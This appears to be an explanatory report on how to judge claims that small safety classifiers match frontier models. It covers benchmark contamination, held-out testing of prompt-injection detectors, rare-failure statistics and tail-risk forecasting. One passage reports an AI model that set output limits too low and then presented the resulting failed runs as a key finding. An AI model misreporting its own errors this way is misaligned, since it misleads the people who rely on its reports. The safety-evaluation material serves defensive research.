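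Tests on real work can help tell these cases apart. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it sets for employees. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step. That level of mastery is useful for charts because a person can reject a bad one and ask for another. A filter that catches threats would need to pass a much stricter test, because nobody reviews the messages it lets through.

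Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score on the remaining tasks, but each met only 65% of the grading criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from a later test, in which none of the six models met the standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

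Opposite strengths can also cancel out in the index. For the earlier pair of models, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. The two models also tied on Epoch's real work, so similar index scores do sometimes go with similar performance on the job.

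Benchmarks also tend to leave out work that is hard to grade. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues recognized this as a serious mistake because they read the work. Their grades reflect one organization's tasks and standards, so the same models may do better or worse in other jobs.

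## Can a high score reflect the test data rather than the task?

A high score can reflect the test data rather than the task in at least three ways. The model's training data may contain the test items or close variants of them. The developer may have tried many versions of the model and kept the one that did best on a known test. Or the model may rely on a dataset shortcut, a feature that predicts the label because it reveals which dataset an item came from.

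Inflated scores distort a claim that two models perform equally only if one score is inflated more than the other. If contamination adds five points to a small model's score and nothing to the frontier model's, and the two models tie, the small model would have scored five points lower without contamination.

A small classifier trained on public collections is at risk of all three problems. Benchmarks often draw on the same collections as the training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) discloses that its 0.6-billion-parameter guard model was trained on data that overlaps with Aegis-2.0, a public dataset also used to test it. The paper also flags a rival guard model from NVIDIA for leakage from the same dataset. Small classifiers take little compute to retrain, so a developer can try dozens of versions. Developers who merge several public datasets to get enough examples may also create shortcuts.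 A frontier model may have seen the test on the web, but the people comparing it with a small model have usually done much less to fit it to that test.

### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a classifier's score depends on being trained on other items from the same datasets. The task was to detect malicious prompts, such as jailbreaks and prompt injections, in 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The main classifier was a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations, the values the model computes as it processes a prompt.

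In standard cross-validation, Fomin pooled the prompts, trained the classifier on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest, so items from the same dataset appeared in both the training and test sets. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin trained the classifier on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, which means the chance of the classifier ranking a random harmless prompt as more likely to be malicious than a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

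In many of the datasets, a classifier can take a shortcut by inferring a prompt's label from signs of its source. Of the 17 datasets left after Fomin merged two that were nearly identical in design, six contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. One consists of emails from the company Enron, all harmless, so a classifier can learn that anything resembling an Enron email is safe. Another, Mosscap, consists of attempts to extract a password, and every item includes the same instruction to keep that password secret.

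Six of the datasets have an official test set, which allows a direct comparison:

| Dataset | Malicious | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
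| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so small gaps between them mean little. But sampling differences can't easily explain the large gaps. The miss rate on Mosscap rose from 0.5% to 20.6%, and the false-alarm rate on Enron emails rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

The pooled fall of 8.4 points in AUROC understates these cases because nearly a fifth of the prompts come from two large collections of ordinary instructions, on which the classifier was at least 98% accurate even when it had not trained on them. On five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, the gap averaged 12.5 points. Results also varied widely between similar datasets. When each dataset was left out of training in turn, the classifier caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench.

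Fomin also trained a separate classifier to predict which dataset a prompt came from. It was 96.6% accurate with features extracted from the activations and 89.1% accurate with the raw activations. The safety classifier could therefore have used the dataset as a shortcut, but this result does not show that it did. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts caused the gap. Part of the gap may come from differences in what each dataset counts as an attack, since it was largest on a dataset that is half malicious and half harmless. Either way, the safety classifier had learned something about the datasets that did not carry over. The best of seven standard remedies raised accuracy by only 0.7 points.

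The experiment also shows how a tie can disappear. Fomin built the same kind of classifier on four language models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters:

| Underlying model | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC with datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |

The smallest and largest models differed by 0.001 in the standard test and by 0.091 in the stricter one. When Fomin left out a dataset of attacks hidden in software tools' responses, the Llama classifier caught 98.9% of those attacks and the 2-billion-parameter Qwen classifier caught none. Size can't be the whole explanation, because a classifier built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 had an AUROC of 0.910, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter version.

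Gains from specialised training can carry over to new sources. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) tested a model on tasks that use public data services. On 31 tasks from platforms absent from its training data, the model completed 9 within four attempts before the training and 16 after it. This gain of 23 percentage points was larger than the 16-point gain on the full benchmark, though the sample is small and the task is not classification.

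*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that ten guard models also scored far lower on newly written cases than on public ones, by up to 57 points. There were only 145 new cases and they were harder, so contamination is just one possible cause.

### From matched tests to recited answers

An early way to check for contamination was to write a new test that matched an old one. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 problems to match GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, GSM1k. Frontier models scored about the same on both sets, but several smaller models from the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new one. A small model that tied with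 a frontier model on GSM8k could therefore have been behind on GSM1k.

*Excess Separability* (2026) notes that such a gap could equally mean the new problems were harder in some way nobody had matched across the two sets. That seems less likely here, because people solved slightly more of the new problems in 15 minutes (an average of 4.4, against 4.1 of the old ones).

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It let four base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) keep writing after they had answered a test question. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 80% of GSM8k. Its average score over 20 benchmarks was 85.2%, the highest of the four. When every leaked item counted as wrong, its average fell to 68.6%, the lowest of the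 four, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points.

The adjusted score understates ERNIE's ability. Its score on one programming test fell from 100% to 3.7%, and the model could surely have solved some of those problems without seeing them first. Its true average is probably between 68.6% and 85.2%. The other three models' averages also fall within that range, so we can't tell where ERNIE ranks among them.

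Large models' scores can also reflect the test data, although in 2024 they seemed not to. On 89 coding tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 83.8% on the original versions and 68.0% on modified ones. The modifications may have made some tasks harder, but *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports that on 9 of 63 tasks, the model's output included rules found only in a benchmark's hidden tests, compared with one task for its predecessor. Comparing a small model with a contaminated frontier model could make the small model look worse than it is.

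Contamination can raise a small model's score a lot. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 53.3% when the benchmarks' items were added to its training data.

Developers try to keep test items out of training data by removing training items that share long strings of text with a test, but such filters miss rewordings. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that pose essentially the same problem as a test item in different words. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in a harder set from programming competitions. The most effective standard filter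 removed only 6.5% of the duplicates.

They then trained models on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. Even when the reworded items made up about 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate they estimated for real training data, accuracy on unseen items rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise, although the related benchmark for MuSR was so hard that the model scored close to chance. These results, like Fomin's, mean that a good score on randomly held-out items from a dataset is weak evidence that a model will do well on anything else.

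Some parity claims rest on tests that are years old. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard an F1 of 82.9% on a moderation dataset from 2022, compared with 79.8% for gpt-5-thinking. There is no sign that either model was trained on the test items, but the scores can't rule it out.

### Contamination from a teacher model

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. A developer who distils a commercial model rarely knows what data it was trained on, so the student might inherit its contamination without the developer knowing.

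A high score can reflect the test data rather than the task, as Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) showed in an extreme case in *Data Laundering*. They trained a small teacher model on the test questions of GPQA, a hard science exam with four options per question. A student model of the same size, with only two layers, then learned from the teacher's outputs on a separate set of medical questions. The student scored 73.9% on GPQA without training on any of the exam's questions, close to the 77.3% of OpenAI's o1, a frontier model at the time. Without the contaminated teacher, it scored 25.8%, about the same as guessing. In the same study, Llama students with 1 billion to 3 billion parameters reached only 30% to 39%.

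The effect also appears when test data is a tiny part of the teacher's training data. Kalal, Parry and MacAvaney (2024), in *Training on the Test Model*, studied models that rank search results. They added test data to a teacher's training set, in some cases less than 0.1% of the examples, and trained students to copy the teacher's document rankings. The students' score for the top ten results rose from 0.604 to 0.718 on a collection of Covid research, but fell slightly on another test, from 0.705 to 0.686.

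The evidence is weaker for students that learn only from text a teacher has written, as many small models do. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher on GPQA questions and had it answer general questions unrelated to GPQA. A student with 0.6 billion parameters that trained on these answers scored 31.3% on GPQA, compared with 26.3% for one whose teacher was not trained on GPQA questions. That is a difference of ten correct answers out of 198. When the students trained only on sequences of numbers written by the teachers, the difference was three correct answers. Most of the results come from a single training run, and the students belonged to the same model family as their teachers.

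None of these experiments involved a safety classifier, but they are a good reason to test a distilled classifier on items written after its teacher's training ended, because searching the student's own training data would not reveal whether the teacher had trained on the test items.

### Tuning against a known test

A developer can also overfit to a test without training on it, by choosing the version of a model that scores highest. Suppose 15 versions of a classifier have a true accuracy of 85% and their errors are unrelated. On a 50-item test, the best score will be about 93% on average. On a 10,000-item test, it will be about 85.6%. Versions of the same model share many errors, so the real effect is smaller, but it is still a serious problem on small tests.

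Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report a case of this kind. They developed a prompt-attack detector with 47 million parameters and compared many versions of it on the same 50 synthetic items. The final version had an F1 of 0.77 at the default threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at a threshold of 0.65. On a separate set of 200 items, its best F1 was 0.71, even with a threshold chosen on those items. Half of the 200 were harmful, so flagging every item would have given an F1 of 0.67.

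Neves and colleagues warn against using the final test set to set a threshold. But tuning probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the two tests contained different kinds of items. A rival detector from the company ProtectAI scored a perfect 1.00 on the 50-item test and 0.00 on the 200-item test. Neves and colleagues take this as evidence of memorization, but a simpler explanation is that the detector is designed for prompt injection, while the 200 items test for harmful content. Fomin found that the same detector caught every attempt to extract a password but none of the plainly harmful requests.

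The usual remedy is to set a test aside and use it once. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* describes four held-out sets and identifies the three that influenced decisions during development. The developers ran the fourth only after the model was final, so a reader can give its result more weight.

### When a company tests on its own traffic

Airbnb could reply that much of this is irrelevant. Its small classifier only has to work on Airbnb's content, and Gibson and Elmalaha tested it on held-out examples of that content. To measure how well a model handles a company's current traffic, a random sample of that traffic is the right test. A shortcut that works on all of the traffic is a legitimate way to classify it. For instance, if most violations reuse the same few templates, a classifier that recognises those templates will catch most violations, and its score on 18 public datasets would be a poor measure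 of its value to the company.

This reply assumes that the sample represents the traffic, which it may not if staff label only the content that users report or an existing filter flags. On Bluesky, for example, posts that the moderation service had already labelled were harmful far more often than random ones. A random split also makes the test too easy if one spammer posts the same message a thousand times, because copies end up in both the training and test data. Putting all of an account's messages on the same side of the split reduces this problem.

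Even a representative sample goes out of date. The company may enter a new market or change its policy, and people trying to evade the filter will change their wording once they learn what it blocks. The small model's advantage comes from fitting the old traffic closely, so when the traffic changes, it may lose more accuracy than the frontier model, and the two would no longer perform equally.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard model that its developers retrained over six rounds as new scenarios appeared. In each round, they trained a fresh model on the data kept from all scenarios so far. Before deploying it, they checked its F1 on the new scenario and its largest drop in F1 on any earlier one. The second check matters because a model can improve on new attacks while getting worse at old ones. The procedure would be safer if it also limited the miss rate.

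### Fresh, private and time-split tests

A fresh test, made of items created after the models' training ended, rules out verbatim contamination, at least until someone publishes it. But a lower score on it may only mean the new items are harder. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) addresses this by fixing a benchmark's definition and grading rules, then drawing new tasks under them. On 552 new tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, so the newer model still scored higher. New tasks can also repeat old ones by accident. In one of the paper's five benchmarks, 58 of the new tasks were already in the original set.

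A private test stays useful for longer, but it is hard to keep completely secret. To test proprietary models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send the problems to the companies that ran the models, so they held a few back in case the others leaked. A private test can also resemble public data. A language model wrote the 50 private items used for GuardNet and may have reproduced well-known attacks. Developers can still tune against a private test, and its scores can still saturate.

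In a time-split test, a developer trains a model on data up to a certain date and tests it on later data. Of the three, it is the most useful for a company with its own traffic, because only it measures how well a model performs when that traffic changes. The test period has to be long enough for changes to occur. *SIFT* (2026), which describes a model that ranks search filters at Airbnb, reports results on a held-out seven-day window. That may be enough for search filters, but a week might pass without any new kind of attack. Someone also has to label the later data, including a random sample of what the safety filter let through.

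To check a parity claim with any of these tests, a developer has to run both models on the old test and the new one. If both lose ten points, the new items may be harder, and the models are still tied. If the small model loses twelve points and the frontier model loses three, the original tie probably depended on the old test data.

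## How much can a benchmark say about rare failures?

A benchmark can rule out common failures, but a model with a perfect score on it may still fail thousands of times in real traffic. Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs, and we test it on n inputs, each an independent random draw. The probability that it never fails is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence, we set this probability to 5%:

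(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million requests. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 tests can't show that.

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. If the model fails once, the number of tests needed rises to about 474,000. For 99% confidence, the general formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives about 460,000 tests without a failure.

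Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a model would get through a test without a failure:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
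| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, testing it on 299 gives a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

Two models can therefore both show zero failures on a benchmark even if one fails far more often than the other. Suppose one fails once in a million inputs and the other once in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. On a 1,000-item test, the worse model has a 61% chance of a perfect score, so the two will most likely tie.

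For a miss rate, n counts only the truly harmful cases. The invented test of 1,000 messages had 100 of these, so even a classifier that caught them all could have a miss rate of about 3%. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample needs about 300 million messages to include 300,000 harmful ones. The rule also applies to slices of a test. A classifier that catches all 50 death threats in a test could still miss almost 6% of them in use. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, recommends the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, including within age or sex groups.

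A published failure rate of 0% may not mean zero failures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines developers' reports and points out that "0%" without a denominator or a rounding rule doesn't establish an exact count. For example, 49 failures on a 10,000-item test is a rate of 0.49%, which rounds to 0%.

### Independent tests from the right traffic

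Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them will probably handle the others. To correct for this, Kaur uses a standard formula that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so a thousand prompts count as about 294 independent ones. If the model passes them all, the rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1% instead of 0.3%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide because the correction was designed for variances, not counts of zero.

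Adding a second filter doesn't remove the need for testing. Suppose either of two filters can block a message, and each has passed 1,000 tests without a failure, which gives each a failure bound of 0.3%. Models often share errors, so we can't multiply 0.3% by 0.3% and conclude that both fail on at most about one message in 110,000. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound from 2020 that doesn't assume the failures are unrelated. For two such filters, it is 3 divided by the total number of tests, or 0.15%. Any message that gets past both filters is a failure for each, so their tests can be added together, but this only halves the bound for a single filter.

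Benchmark prompts also have to resemble the queries a model receives in use. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. The real queries were mostly ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur found no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

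A perfect benchmark score puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless there is reason to think that the test inputs resemble those the model receives in use. An input that makes up a millionth of the test traffic may become common once someone discovers that it gets past the filter and posts it online. The failure rate would then rise even though the model hadn't changed.

Testers can get more evidence from each attempt by looking for failures. Suppose skilled attackers would get past a poor filter in 90% of their campaigns and past a good one in 10%. A failed campaign is nine times as likely with the good filter. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 items to provide as much evidence on whether a failure rate is one in 1,000 or one in 2,000. However, a campaign counts as one trial however many messages the attackers send, and someone has to measure the 90%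 and 10% success rates on filters of known quality. The result also doesn't show how often the filter fails in ordinary traffic.

### Random and repeatable failures

Even when the test inputs are perfectly representative, a failure rate doesn't show whether the same inputs fail every time. Two models can both fail on 0.1% of requests, one because it has a 0.1% chance of failing on any input, and the other because it always fails on one input in 1,000 and never on the rest.

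| | Fails at random | Always fails on the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 inputs, run once each | 1 failure on average, 37% chance of none | 1 failure on average, 37% chance of none |
| 1,000 inputs, run 100 times each | about 100 failures, spread over about 95 inputs | 100 failures for each bad input in the sample, 37% chance of none |
| A failed input, run 10 more times | 99% chance of no further failure | 10 further failures |
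| Chance that two runs on an input both fail | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |

If each input is a fresh random draw and is run only once, the number of failures has exactly the same distribution for both models, so no sample size can tell them apart. Rerunning the same inputs tells the models apart quickly once a failure occurs.

Retries help only with random failures. A filter that misses a threat at random will probably catch it on a second run, though flagging a message if either run flags it also adds false alarms. If the filter always misses that threat, the operator needs a different model. An attacker can retry too. If a filter has a random 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a harmful message on each attempt, someone who sends the message 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it through at least once. If the filter always misses the same messages and always catches the rest, resending doesn't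 help, because a message that is caught once will be caught every time.

Repeating inputs is also a poor substitute for testing new ones. For the second model, running each of 1,000 inputs 100 times gives no more information about the failure rate than running each once.

A small classifier that computes a score directly is probably closer to the second model. When Khan and Tiwari reran their uncompressed classifier, none of its decisions changed. A frontier model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict usually involves some randomness, so more of its failures may be random. A retry could therefore help one of these models more than the other, even if their miss rates are equal.

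Published counts don't always show how often a model gives harmful responses. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but reported only the number of prompts with a harmful response, so a reader can't calculate what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

### What repeated sampling finds

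*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) compares a conventional safety test with one that repeats each prompt many more times. Broadwater tested GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on prompts from AirBench, five for each category of risk. In the conventional test, each model answered every prompt three times at temperature 0. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and 0 makes it as predictable as possible.) In the larger test, each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Another language model judged the answers.

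In the conventional test, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. In the deeper test, many prompts that had looked safe sometimes produced failures, and models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), Broadwater's fuller account, gives details for two models with nearly equal scores. It lists 90 prompts, consistent with five in each of 18 categories, while the other paper gives about 225.

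| | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, 3 answers per prompt | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Harmful answers, 100 answers per prompt | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Answers without a clear refusal | 0.5% | 14.1% |
| Gibberish | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| All failures | 7.8% | 19.5% |

The gap between the models' failure rates depends on what counts as a failure. Gemma's rate is 4.2 times as high if only harmful answers count, 11.4 times as high if missing refusals also count, and 2.5 times as high if gibberish counts too.

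Broadwater concludes that a few answers per prompt understate the risk. They do understate the number of prompts that ever fail, but this can't be true of the average failure rate, because the average over three answers estimates the same quantity as the average over 100, only less precisely. The benchmark gives 1 for a safe answer, 0.5 for a missing refusal and 0 for anything worse. If we score the 100 answers per prompt this way, gpt-oss-20b gets 0.92 and Gemma gets 0.88, well below their scores in the table. The three-answer test had 270 answers per model, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The two tests probably differed in some other way, such as how they combined the answers. The difference between the two models in the 100-answer test is still informative, but it is weak evidence that repeating the prompts was enough to reveal that difference.

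In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. They first collected one answer per request, with each model always picking the most likely next word. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to five requests (1.6%), and Phi-4 to three (1.0%). They then sampled 10,000 answers to every request. Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of requests, Qwen to 63.9% and Phi-4 to 27.1%.

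These figures are not failure rates, because a request counts whether the model complies once in 10,000 attempts or every time. They are also very sensitive to errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would have at least one flag even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The judge must have been more accurate than that on a fifth model, Olmo-3-7B, which had flags on only 17.9% of requests, but it may have been less accurate on the others.

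### Forecasting the worst input

Nobody can run a billion test queries, but the near misses in a small test may indicate how bad the worst query in a large deployment will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method based on this idea:

1. For each test query, estimate the *elicitation probability* p, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A model can refuse every time in a test and still have a p of one in a million.
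2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p but has no upper or lower limit. It is −2.63 for one in a million, −2.22 for one in 10,000 and 0.37 for one in two.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one estimate S, the share of queries that would score higher.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. For a deployment with n queries, find the score that only one query in n exceeds, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

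The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which ln S falls in a straight line at high scores.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ for the worst query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, so it would shrink to 2.67 for the worst query in 10,000, 1.78 for the worst in 100,000 and 1.19 for the worst in a million. The model would then show the behaviour about 6.5% of the time on the worst of a million queries, although its rate on each of the 1,000 queries tested was at most 1 in 10,000.

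Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's output probabilities without sampling. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

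However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least 3,000. Many of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, so they were small in absolute terms. In a more realistic test, which sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

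Comparing two forecasts is harder than making one. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues used their method to predict which of two models would write the more effective attack within a fixed budget. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time. Forecasts like these could reveal that one of two models with equal average scores has a much worse tail risk (the risk from rare or extreme failures), but they are too imprecise to show that the tail risks are equal.

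The forecast also assumes that the highest scores continue along the same line. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested this assumption in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, using real user prompts marked as toxic and measuring the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

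They divide the error into three parts. The first is noise, because the line depends on a few points. The second is curvature, which makes the forecast too low if the tail bends towards higher risk and too high if it bends the other way. The third comes from rare kinds of input that appear in deployment but not in the test. If one prompt in 100,000 is in a language that the model handles badly, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none, and it may be impossible to infer the problem from the other prompts. Fitting a better curve doesn't fix this. Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tuned models to make their tails easier to forecast, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings.

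A similar forecast might work for a small classifier, based on how close its score on a harmful message comes to the threshold. But Chegini and colleagues found that a classifier can be as confident about its misses as about its correct flags, and the forecast would then give little warning.

### Estimating a very small probability

Jones and colleagues' method needs an elicitation probability for each query, and measuring a small probability by sampling takes many samples. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 500 samples will contain no harmful answers 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects the estimate for the change in distribution.

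They first make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the pattern in its internal activations that is associated with refusing. They then sample k answers from the unsafe version and calculate

Q = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

where p(xᵢ) is the probability of answer xᵢ under the original model, q(xᵢ) is its probability under the unsafe version, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose there is only one possible harmful answer, with a probability of one in 10,000 under the original model and one in two under the unsafe one. Each harmful sample then has a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples will be harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or one in 10,000, as it should be.

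Real models have countless possible answers, and a few with very large weights can make the estimate erratic. The unsafe version has to stay close to the original to prevent this. Angell and colleagues either blend the two models' probabilities or use the unsafe version to write only the beginning of an answer and the original to finish it. They use a small share of the queries to choose the settings.

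The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. The reference estimates came from 10,000 ordinary samples per query, which is too few to confirm the much smaller probabilities that the method also produces, some below one in a billion.

Small changes in wording had a large effect. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when users phrase the request differently.

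Jones and colleagues also used estimates for 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups, making prediction easier than it would be for new requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a different way to estimate rare events and suggests that its estimates could also improve these forecasts.

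The method needs access to the model's parameters. A company could apply it to its own small model but not to a proprietary frontier model, unless the developer ran it for them. It also doesn't help with a classifier that always returns the same verdict for a given input, because the probability of failure on each input is then 0 or 1.

### Average loss and the worst cases

Once failures have costs, a test can report the worst cases separately from the average. The expected loss is the average cost over all cases. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst cases only, such as the worst 1%. As a formula,

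CVaR = 1/(1 − β) × ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from β to 1

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of cases do not exceed, and β is 0.99 for the worst 1%. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that expected loss and CVaR are both weighted averages of these costs. Expected loss gives every case the same weight, and CVaR gives weight only to the cases above β.

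Suppose two models each make 20 errors on 1,000 messages. Each of model A's errors has a severity of 5. Nineteen of model B's errors have a severity of 1, and the other, a missed death threat, has a severity of 81.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% |
| Expected loss per message | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CVaR, worst 5% (50 messages) | 2 | 2 |
| CVaR, worst 1% (10 messages) | 5 | 9 |
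| CVaR, worst 0.1% (1 message) | 5 | 81 |

The models tie on accuracy and expected loss, but B's worst cases are much worse. CVaR shows this difference only if the share of worst cases it averages is smaller than the failure rate. The worst 5% includes every error both models made, so they still tie, with a total loss of 100 each. A very small share leaves too few cases to rely on, and the last row depends on a single message. CVaR also can't include failures that never occurred in the test.

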